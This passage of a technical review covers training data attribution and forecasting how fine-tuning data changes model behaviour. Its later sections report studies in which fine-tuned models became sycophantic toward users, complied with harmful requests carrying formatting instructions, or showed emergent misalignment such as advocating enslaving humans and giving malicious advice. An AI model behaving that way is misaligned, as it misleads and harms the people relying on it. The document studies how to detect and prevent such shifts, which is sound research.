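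- **Parameter changes don't track behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmful or harmless data moved the parameters the same distance, but the models then complied with 91% and 0.5% of harmful requests. This is a weak objection, because the influence formula uses the direction of the movement as well as its length.

These tests mostly measured whether a method found examples of the expected kind, not whether removing them would change the model. In the test closest to a retraining check, the researchers fine-tuned models on only the selected examples. The representation method's selections worked better on two datasets and about equally well on a third. The results still show that those three methods are unreliable for finding harmful data, a common use for them.

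Comparing representations did badly throughout the invented-fact tests in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, so it isn't a general solution either. It may work well for finding examples of a certain type but poorly for finding the one a model learned a particular fact from.

### How far the methods agree

Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler alternatives sometimes did as well or better. When they paraphrased the text in the fact-tracing task to reduce word overlap, BM25 did worse than the attribution methods.

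The toxicity test hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. Accuracy dropped substantially when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble unsafe examples in subject and style. A developer trying to make a model safer by removing unsafe answers would probably make it less safe if they removed refusals by mistake.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how closely attribution methods agree with one another. They fine-tuned seven models of up to eight billion parameters on each of five datasets, then used 12 methods to rank 1,000 documents. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-similarity models, or shared words. Rankings from different types of method had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and text-similarity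 methods was negligible. This pattern held across models and datasets.

Even gradient methods with and without a curvature correction had negligible rank correlation with each other. But one method's scores usually predicted which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of documents.

A less comfortable explanation is that some predictors may have learned to reverse a method's order, since the study fitted a separate predictor for each test question. With only one method's score as input, a predictor's accuracy should be about $(1+|\tau|)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, so an accuracy of 0.75 could mean a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. If the sign varied between questions, the average correlation could be near zero while the accuracy stayed high. For a forecaster, a reversed sign means predicting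 that the model will improve when it will get worse. The study included no retraining, so it can't show which method was right.

### Predicting the size of the effect

None of the pretraining studies that retrained models tested whether influence scores predict the size of a change. The scores in Dai and colleagues' study and *Under the Influence* could not have predicted it, because both studies adjusted for the length of the training gradient, as TrackStar does. If two passages have gradients that point in the same direction, but one gradient is ten times as long, both passages get the same score after this adjustment, so adding up the scores can't predict the effect of removing both.

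Two changes to the gradients make the scores better at finding influential text but move them away from the derivative needed to forecast the size of an effect. The first is scaling gradients to length 1. In Chang and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia sentences, this raised the rank score of a simple gradient method from 0.064 to 0.266 and almost doubled the effect of the passages it selected. The second is replacing the gradient of the training loss with the log-odds gradient, which also improves the ranking.

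Fine-tuning provides better evidence about the size of effects. MAGIC predicted the losses of a retrained Gemma-2B well, though only for runs with the same random choices. For pretraining, the study of a 52-billion-parameter model kept its scores in usable units, as changes in the log-probability of an answer. Testing those scores would require removing enough high-scoring sequences for the predicted change to be visible, then pretraining again. The researchers could start with their 810-million-parameter model, which would take far less compute to retrain.

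## Using smaller models and broader groups of data

Few researchers can afford to pretrain even an 810-million-parameter model many times, so forecasts about large models usually depend on shortcuts. One is to train small proxy models on the changed data and assume that a large model would respond the same way. Another is to forecast the effects of whole sources or topics, which may number only a few dozen, instead of millions of separate documents.

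### How closely small models follow large ones

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training distributions. Six were samples of particular sources, such as books, scientific articles and Wikipedia. The other four came from data-selection methods, one of which was designed to choose the least helpful text. The smaller models also trained on less text, so the largest model took 370 times as much compute as the smallest despite having only 19 times as many parameters.

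The researchers measured each model's loss on six test sets and found that the distributions that suited the small models generally suited the large ones too. The losses of 57-million-parameter proxies, which took 175 times less compute, correlated strongly with those of the largest models. For the 40-million-parameter proxies, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of questions with short factual answers.

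A small model can be a useful proxy even if it does poorly on the task. On HellaSwag, some small models chose the right sentence ending no more often than chance, but their losses still tracked those of the large models. Loss can fall well before accuracy rises above chance.

The agreement is probably strong partly because the ten distributions differ so much. A model trained on software documentation will predict novels worse than one trained on books, whatever its size. Dropping 200 of 10,000 support answers is a far subtler change. The closest evidence for changes like that comes from a small experiment with images. Khaddaj et al. trained two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one with 64 times as many parameters as the other. They removed up to 10% of the training images, chosen at random, by influence or by similarity to a test image, and in some cases up to 75% of the test image's class.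 The two networks' margins had a roughly linear relationship across these removals, but the experiment covered only four test images.

### Attribution scores from a small model

Those experiments compared small and large models trained on the same data, but they don't show whether attribution scores computed on a small model can predict a large model's behavior. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this by computing TRAK scores on ImageNet networks of different widths and checking them against retrained copies of the widest network.

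The LDS was 0.21 with the widest network's own scores and at least 0.19 with scores from smaller networks, even those 1,000 times smaller. Using a proxy therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy was already low, since a rank correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the ranks. The researchers blame the low LDS on both the attribution method and the seed noise in retraining, and warn that a better method might depend more on the size of the proxy. TRAK may miss the effects that differ between small and large networks.

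### Choosing between pretraining datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can guide the choice between datasets, which is the decision developers usually want proxies for. They pretrained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to one billion parameters, and three seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size also gave higher average accuracy on ten benchmarks at one billion parameters.

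Rankings from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which dataset would produce the better billion-parameter model for about 80% of pairs of datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. The smaller models use about 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter ones. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 decisions would be wrong. Many of those are probably near-ties, where the wrong choice makes little difference. Seed noise also causes some of the errors, since the standard deviation between runs of the largest models was as high as two percentage points for some datasets on most tasks.

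The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a trend to results from several model sizes and extending it to the target size. None led to better decisions than using a single small size with the same compute, even though a trend can reveal that one dataset will overtake another as models grow.

There is little evidence from larger models. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on subsets of data selected with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rankings of the subsets under the two models had a correlation of 0.82. This was a single check, but it is closer to the developer's problem because all the subsets came from one pool of fine-tuning data.

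### Abilities that small models lack

If small models can't do a task at all, their accuracy is near chance whichever dataset they trained on, so ranking the datasets by accuracy is useless. Magnusson and colleagues partly solved this by measuring the probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of its accuracy. On two code-writing tests, this raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to about 80%, even though they were still predicting the large model's accuracy.

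The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests. Decisions on those tests became more than 80% accurate only when the researchers also judged the large models by the probability they gave to correct solutions. Small models could therefore forecast which dataset would make correct solutions more probable, but not which would lead to more solved problems. A likely reason is that even the billion-parameter models solved so few problems that their accuracy was mostly noise.

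*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also warns that experiments with tiny models tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code, because the models haven't trained enough. A proxy model may have to be large enough to show some sign of these abilities, which would reduce much of the compute saved by using a smaller model.

### Why rankings reverse

Dataset rankings can change even when the model's size doesn't. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a popular web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset was better at one learning rate, and the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one.

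A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate $\eta$, the loss on a validation set changes by approximately

$$-\eta a+\tfrac12\eta^2c,$$

where $a$ measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and $c$ measures the curvature along the step. Suppose dataset A has $a=1$ and $c=8$, while B has $a=0.9$ and $c=4$. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0088. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so B now looks better.

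Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the curvature of the loss matters less. They ranked 23 datasets using proxies and compared the rankings with those from a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. This is strong evidence that the method works for models of up to a billion parameters that see each document once, but the experiments didn't cover repeated data.

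Repetition also causes forecasting errors when good data is scarce. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of good text and plans a run of 1.6 billion tokens, a quarter of them from that text. The run would repeat the good text four times. A trial run with the same mixture and a sixteenth of the tokens would use only a quarter of the good text and repeat none of it. The trial would therefore make good text look more valuable than it will be in the full run. The developer can correct this by cutting the supply of good text to a sixteenth as well, so that the trial also repeats it four times.

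In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested this correction by mixing Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text estimated from a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens was off by 0.85 without the correction and by 0.10 with it. However, the correction increased the error from 0.25 to 0.55 for a 30-million-parameter model. The trials also used the same model as the full run, so they don't show that the best mixture is the same for larger models.

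The best number of repetitions can depend on model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss when Wikipedia-derived text was repeated 36 times rather than 24, but an 80-million-parameter model's loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36.

### Regression on data mixtures

Proxy models can also supply the data for a datamodel with very few inputs. *RegMix* (2024) does this for the shares of different sources in pretraining data:

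1. Choose random mixtures, each with shares that add up to 1.
2. Train a tiny model on each mixture and record its loss on a validation set.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the shares.
4. Predict the loss for many untested mixtures, and train the large model on the best one.

*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes RegMix's main experiment, which used 17 data sources and 512 models, each with a million parameters excluding the word-embedding layers. That is about 30 runs per source, compared with six per image for the CIFAR-10 datamodels. With embeddings again excluded, the 512 runs together took about 2% of the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens.

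Because the shares add up to 1, the regression can't forecast the effect of adding code unless the user specifies what the code replaces. Code might help if it replaces low-quality web text and hurt if it replaces scientific articles.

To measure accuracy, researchers leave some mixtures out when fitting the regression. *GEM* (2026), for example, fits it to 205 mixtures and calculates the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses on another 51. *Olmix* (2026) observes that each method has its own kind of regression, supported by a strong reported fit. But a strong fit is easier to achieve on random mixtures, because they differ so much. Across eight of RegMix's mixtures, the share of general web text ranged from 3% to 55%. A developer choosing among good mixtures has to distinguish between much more similar ones.

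The chosen mixture must also suit the large model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, notes that these methods rely on the assumption that mixtures rank in much the same order for small and large models. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RegMix-D*, found some practical support for this. They used the proxies' losses during training to predict the best mixture for each stage of a larger run. With only 128 proxies, their method chose data that gave a billion-parameter model better results than RegMix's choice. The forecasts were therefore useful for choosing data, though this result doesn't show that the predicted losses were accurate.

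### Tracing abilities to 576 groups of text

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used attribution scores to study broad groups of pretraining data for OLMo3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They call the link between an ability and the training data that supports it "capability provenance". They combined 24 topics, such as literature, with 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums, to get 576 groups. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, scored them with TrackStar, and averaged the scores within each group to reduce noise. The project took about 37,000 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors.

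Performance on benchmarks of science reasoning, scientific knowledge and social-science knowledge depended heavily on technical documentation. Performance on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, depended more on literature, social life and customer support. Across the 576 groups, SocialIQA's scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark.

One unusual group, customer-support text about literature, accounts for much of this difference. Its standardised score for SocialIQA was 16.0, which contributes 44% of the variance across all 576 groups, and its scores for the two knowledge benchmarks were strongly negative. If the reported correlations are ordinary Pearson correlations, this group alone lowered them by 0.16 to 0.20. The researchers say that no single group drives the difference, but the comparison would be more convincing if it left this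 group out.

They checked the scores by unlearning. For each topic, they made the model forget the highest-scoring documents and, in a separate run, random documents on the same topic. On SocialIQA, there was strong statistical evidence that forgetting the high-scoring documents lowered accuracy more. The evidence for this was weak on scientific knowledge, and there was none on social-science knowledge. On science reasoning, forgetting random documents was typically slightly more harmful.

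Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so this comparison tests whether the scores identify the right documents within a topic, not whether they identify the right topics. Unlearning may give different results from retraining, and TrackStar's scores can't predict how many points of accuracy the model would lose if a group of data were removed from training.

Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, cautions in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* that the results are not a recipe for improving social reasoning by adding literature. According to a later abstract of the study, listed by the research programme MATS, the unlearning result also held for two other models with published data, but each had its own map of useful groups. A developer therefore can't assume that OLMo's map applies to a model trained on different data.

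### A budget for twenty removals

Suppose a developer is considering removing any one of 20 groups of data, such as all the answers by one author or about one product. Retraining without each group, using three seeds, takes 60 fine-tuning runs, and three more runs on the unchanged data provide a baseline. Measuring each additional output on all 63 models then takes little extra compute.

MAGIC would take as much compute as three to five training runs for one score averaged over all the test questions, but 300 to 500 runs for 100 separate outputs. Repeating the calculation with three seeds triples the compute. The developer should also check the forecasts by retraining the model without the removed data for, say, five of the removals, using the same three seeds, which adds 15 runs.

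A smaller model can also serve as a proxy for the large one. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about a fifth of the compute of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter one, so 63 small runs use about as much compute as 13 or 14 large ones. Retraining the large model on the three best candidates and on the unchanged data, with three seeds each, adds 12 large runs.

| Plan, including checks | One averaged score | 100 separate outputs |
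|---|---|---|
| Retrain on all 20 removals | 63 runs | 63 runs |
| MAGIC with three seeds, then check five removals | 24–30 | 915–1,515 |
| Proxy for all 20, then retrain on the best three | about 26 | about 26 |

With these checks, MAGIC takes less compute than direct retraining for one averaged score when there are more than about seven to nine candidates. For 100 separate outputs, the threshold is about 300 to 500 candidates. The proxy plan works well for both, but it could miss the best removal if that removal isn't in the small model's top three.

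Three seeds may also be too few. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Direct retraining could easily miss a one-point improvement, and the best-looking of 20 removals may rank first partly by chance. The developer should therefore repeat the retraining for that removal with new seeds before relying on the result.

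### Attribution at equal total cost

The budget compares ways of testing removals that the developer has already thought of. Attribution can also suggest new removals, but this takes resources too. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that attribution should have to beat less demanding ways of selecting data when given the same total resources, including those used to discover what to select.

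The paper points out that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it was computed for. It recommends that researchers use attribution to find a general property of helpful data, turn that property into a filter that takes little compute, and test the filter on a new corpus. They would compare it with other methods, including quality classifiers and regression on data mixtures. If attribution took as much compute as two training runs, each of the other methods would get the same amount and could use whatever remained after its own selection step for more training data or trial mixtures. The paper proposes this comparison but reports no experiments.

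Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that scoring 80 million passages with a single 125-million-parameter proxy takes about six times as much compute as training a 760-million-parameter model, but only about 5% of the compute needed to train an eight-billion-parameter model. Attribution is therefore easier to justify when the target model is much larger than the proxy, or when the developer can reuse the resulting filter for several models.

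The alternative is direct ablation, which measures the effect itself by retraining without the data in question. Matlin and colleagues accept that direct ablations, or selectors that need less compute, may be enough for some decisions. They think attribution is worth the compute when a broad group contains both helpful and harmful data, or when competing explanations would lead to different filters.

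Zachary Coalson and his co-authors studied toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Penalising particular influential tokens during training instead reduced it to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, even in models with up to a billion parameters. Testing only the removal of whole documents would have missed this effect. But the study used the same web text throughout, and it remains unclear whether a toxicity classifier would have done as well with the compute used for attribution.

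Direct ablation is better for the developer's 20 removals because the groups are already defined and 63 fine-tuning runs may be feasible. If the developer instead had thousands of suspicious documents and no obvious way to group them, they would first need attribution or a selection method that needs less compute to decide which removals to test.

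## Forecasting changes in broad behavioural traits

Before dropping the 200 careless answers, the developer may want to know whether this will make the support model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter customers and agree with them even when they are wrong. A trait like this can appear in an answer to almost any prompt, so it is much harder to forecast than the loss on one test question.

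### Why a trait is harder to forecast than a loss

To measure a trait, researchers have the model write answers to a set of prompts and ask a judge, usually another language model, to score each answer. The trait score is the average:

$$T(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[J(x,y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer from the model with parameters $\theta$, and $J$ is the judge's score.

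The choice of prompts can even determine whether a trait appears to increase or decrease. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. The table gives percentages before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns from example prompts and answers.

| Model | Abandons a correct answer under pressure | Agrees with the user's opinions | Protects the user's self-image |
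|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 | 71.4 → 91.8 | 41.2 → 76.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 52.9 → 83.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 | 72.1 → 84.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 |

All three models became less likely to give up a correct answer, but more likely to echo the user's opinions and protect the user's self-image. Pretrained models follow instructions poorly, which may explain some of these changes. Even so, a forecast that sycophancy will rise means little without a specified benchmark.

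Influence methods also need the gradient of the measured quantity, and a trait score doesn't have a convenient one. The model picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so nobody can differentiate straight through the finished text. The judge is often a commercial model that returns only a score. Reinforcement learning uses an indirect route:

$$\nabla T=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[J(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

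This requires only the judge's scores and the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, but it is noisy for rare behaviours. Suppose the judge gives 1 to sycophantic answers and 0 to the rest. If 1.8% of answers are sycophantic, only about 18 of 1,000 sampled answers contribute to the estimate. Researchers usually replace the trait with a simpler quantity that has its own gradient.

### Two differentiable stand-ins

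One option is the likelihood of sample answers. For each of $K$ prompts, someone chooses a sycophantic answer $y_k^+$ and an honest answer $y_k^-$, and the measured quantity becomes

$$\phi=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\log p_\theta(y_k^+\mid x_k)-\log p_\theta(y_k^-\mid x_k)\big].$$

Influence functions and MAGIC can both use this directly, but it depends on the wording of the samples, and a model could learn to flatter customers in quite different words.

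The alternative is to use a concept direction. Each layer of a language model represents a text $x$ as a long list of numbers, its activations $a(x)$. If sycophantic answers tend to shift the activations in a consistent direction $v$, the projection $v\cdot a(x)$ measures how far they lie along it. The projection is less tied to particular words, but it describes the model's internal state, which can change without altering the answers.

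Neither stand-in is on the same scale as the trait. If a model gives the sycophantic answer to a prompt with probability $p$ and the honest answer otherwise, then $\phi$ for that prompt is the log-odds of sycophancy, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a one-unit increase multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Sycophantic answers before | After a one-unit rise | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 |
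| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |

Averaging over prompts makes this worse. If half of the prompts start at 1.8% and half at 50%, a one-unit rise in $\phi$ on the first half adds 1.5 points to the average rate, while the same rise on the second half adds 11.6. The average of $\phi$ rises by 0.5 in both cases. Small changes are also hard to verify. In a test with 240 answers, a rise from 1.8% to 4.7% is an increase from about 4 sycophantic answers to 11.

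*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports both a likelihood-based proxy for misalignment and judged behaviour for the same three models. All three had emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The misaligned share of answers was 26.8% for the model trained on medical data, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. On ten held-out pairs of fixed answers, the preference for the misaligned answer rose by 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 respectively. The proxy correctly indicated that all three models got worse, but its increase was only slightly larger for the finance model, which misbehaved over a quarter more often than the others. However, the test used only ten pairs, and all the answers came from the medical model.

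### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or "evil". The method can score training data before anyone trains on it:

1. Collect answers that show the trait and similar answers that don't.
2. Average the activations of each set at one layer. The difference between the two averages is $v$.
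3. Add $v$ to the activations while the model writes, and then subtract it. If the trait gets stronger and then weaker, the direction probably captures it.
4. For each training example, have the model write its own answer to the same prompt, and calculate how much further along $v$ the training answer lies.

Step 4 gives a score called the projection difference:

$$s_i=v\cdot\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\big],$$

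where $y_i$ is the training answer and $y_i'$ is the model's own. The comparison matters because an answer the model would already give teaches it little. Here are two invented examples from the developer's data:

| Training answer | Its projection | Projection of the model's own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks a loyal customer warmly | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Accepts a customer's false claim about a warranty | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

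The thank-you note lies further along the direction, but the false claim would probably do more to make the model sycophantic.

Chen et al. showed that persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will bring out a chosen trait. For this to work, the vector must still correspond to the same trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from successive pretraining checkpoints and applied them to a later, fine-tuned version of the model. For one trait, vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens of training had no reliable effect, while those from about 3 trillion tokens onwards raised the judge's score by 8.5 to 13 points. This suggests that a vector from a fully pretrained model may still correspond to the same trait after ordinary fine-tuning.

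Yang and colleagues compared whole datasets by their projections onto a sycophancy direction. For each of their three models, the four datasets with the highest projections came from supervised fine-tuning, not from preference training, the later stage that many researchers blame for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues caution that a high projection doesn't prove that a dataset caused the trait.

### From influence functions to projections

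Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concept Influence* how the projection difference, which looks like a rule of thumb, relates to influence functions. Their method, also called Concept Influence, uses the usual influence formula with the projection $v\cdot a(x)$ as the measured quantity.

Let $J_x$ hold the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters for a test prompt, and $J_i$ the same derivatives for training example $i$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, the gradient of the projection is $J_x^\top v$ and the gradient of the training loss is $J_i^\top g_i$. The rate at which the projection changes with the example's weight is then

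$$-v^\top J_x\,H^{-1}J_i^\top g_i.$$

Three approximations turn this into the projection difference:

1. **Ignore the curvature.** Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix gives $-v^\top J_xJ_i^\top g_i$. This treats steep and flat directions alike.
2. **Ignore which parameters the two texts share.** Replacing $J_xJ_i^\top$ with the identity gives $-v\cdot g_i$. The test prompt has now dropped out of the formula.
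3. **Replace the gradient with a difference between answers.** The vector $-g_i$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. The gap between the training answer's activations and those of the model's own answer takes its place.

Leaving out the model's own answer as well gives $v\cdot a(x_i,y_i)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

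The third step is more an analogy than a derivation, since the gradient and the gap may point in different directions. The second step may cause the largest errors when the training data and the test prompts are about different topics. After that step, a flattering answer about refunds gets the same score whether the developer is worried about flattery in refund requests or in questions about mathematics. The approximations also discard scale, so the simpler scores can only rank examples, whereas Concept Influence can in principle estimate how much the projection will change. Even with a perfect estimate of the projection, the developer would still have to predict the judge's score.

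### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using four fine-tuning datasets, each with half normal and half bad examples. The bad halves were biased opinions with invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. A judge scored the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. The researchers then ranked the examples with each method, removed different fractions from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained.

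Ordinary influence functions used the likelihood of the fine-tuned model's answers that the judge rated worst. Concept Influence used the projection for answers chosen in the same way. Both methods therefore require a model already trained on the data, whereas the projection scores require only the original model.

Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, *Concept Influence* reports an evil score of roughly 1% after training on the full dataset and around 10% after training on the selected subset.

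Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and for both traits. The simpler projections also did well when the training data resembled the test prompts, and the projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on Qwen with the opinions and medical data. In tests of the evil trait with the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, which is the kind of failure one would expect from a method that ignores which parameters the training and test texts share.

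One answer from the misaligned Qwen model suggests why a concept direction helps. Asked about revenge, the model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that people can often interpret. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to groups much closer to the trait, about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

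The methods also differ greatly in speed. The middle column gives the time to score 1,000 examples, and the last gives the corresponding time for the developer's 10,000.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds | 3.2 hours |

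The last two rows leave out the time to calculate the inverse curvature.

Bad examples are easier to find when they make up half of a dataset than when they are 200 careless answers among 10,000, so a test on ordinary data is more informative. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training on all of the data raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest produced the same conversational ability and an evil score of 0.8. Part of the benefit may come from training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data used.

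Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) extends persona vectors to preference training, in which each example pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. The method compares the accepted answer with the rejected one instead of the model's own, so an example scores highly if its accepted answer lies further along the direction. Goodfire studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

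Goodfire built the direction from 150 prompts that showed the fault, then removed the 30,000 highest-scoring of about 378,000 examples and repeated the preference training. Harmful answers fell by 63%, more than with a gradient method or a language-model judge, although both of those did better at the smallest removal size. Scoring the data cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the examples, instead of removing the examples, cut harmful answers by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed.

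### Tracing emergent misalignment to web text

Jan Betley and his co-authors described emergent misalignment in 2025. After they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it began to argue for enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. This behaviour is hard to forecast because the training data contains no examples of it, so searching the code for text about enslaving humans would find nothing.

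A leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model learned about villains and other bad characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens those personas. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues investigated which web documents might give rise to these personas in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Fine-tuning on harmless advice about the same subjects produced almost no misaligned answers.

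The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening a single feature in an otherwise normal model sometimes caused misalignment, in up to 62% of answers. They then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. These are only possible sources of the personas, because a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. The documents also came from a similar public collection, because the models' real pretraining data is secret.

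To test whether such text could cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues had a language model write a matching prompt for each selected document and tidy the document into an answer, keeping its content and tone. They also had a language model write new prompts and answers on the same themes. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B, with 1,000 examples and the same learning rate.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
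|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, tidied | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic answers on the same themes | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Synthetic answers based on random documents gave only 4.0%, so the themes mattered as well as the format. The researchers conclude that human-written text doesn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, and that either the question-and-answer structure or the style of machine-written text must contribute substantially.

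The first half of that conclusion is less certain than it seems, because only coherent answers can count as misaligned. After Gemma 2 9B was fine-tuned on the tidied documents at the same learning rate, 2.3% of all its answers were misaligned and 73% were incoherent. The misaligned answers were therefore about 9% of the coherent ones, compared with about 7% for the synthetic data. The fine-tuning may have broken the model's ability to answer questions before any misalignment could show. Random web documents had a similar effect, which also suggests general damage.

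Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had reported a counterexample in June, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on chemistry questions from a public forum, paired with either the most upvoted human answer or the most downvoted one. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. People wrote these answers, but the answers already replied to a question, so the result suggests that the missing ingredient was structure rather than machine-written style. However, the two studies used different models and scoring rules, and it is odd that even the most upvoted answers caused misalignment.

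Vetter's experiment also suggests that training data can change a proxy for a behaviour without producing the behaviour itself. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 documents ranked highest for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, as expected from the ranking. But for the features tested further, the human-written text did not make the models coherently misaligned.

### Ranking examples and forecasting the size of a change

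Filtering and retraining tests only the ranking. Someone deciding whether to train on a dataset also needs to know whether the trait will get noticeably worse, and perhaps by how much.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of whether fine-tuning would cause a given failure, such as sycophancy or deception. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. A failure counts as having emerged if the fine-tuned model chooses the bad option in multiple-choice questions significantly more often than before, and the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning would explain.

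The best forecaster has a language model read the dataset and rate how coherently it pushes towards each failure. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the failure emerged in earlier runs and how often the model chose the bad option before fine-tuning. The tests covered new datasets and five models stronger than those used to fit the forecaster. Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, the forecaster assigned the higher probability to the case where it emerged 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best language model asked directly. The average squared error of its probabilities was 0.134. This is a modest improvement on always forecasting 22%, which would have given an error of 0.172, since the failure emerged in about 22% of the test cases.

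These forecasts don't predict how large a change will be, because a rise that barely passes the threshold counts the same as a huge one. They also predict multiple-choice answers, which are another proxy for behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used their forecaster to filter ordinary chat data, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, however, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without, and the error bars overlapped.

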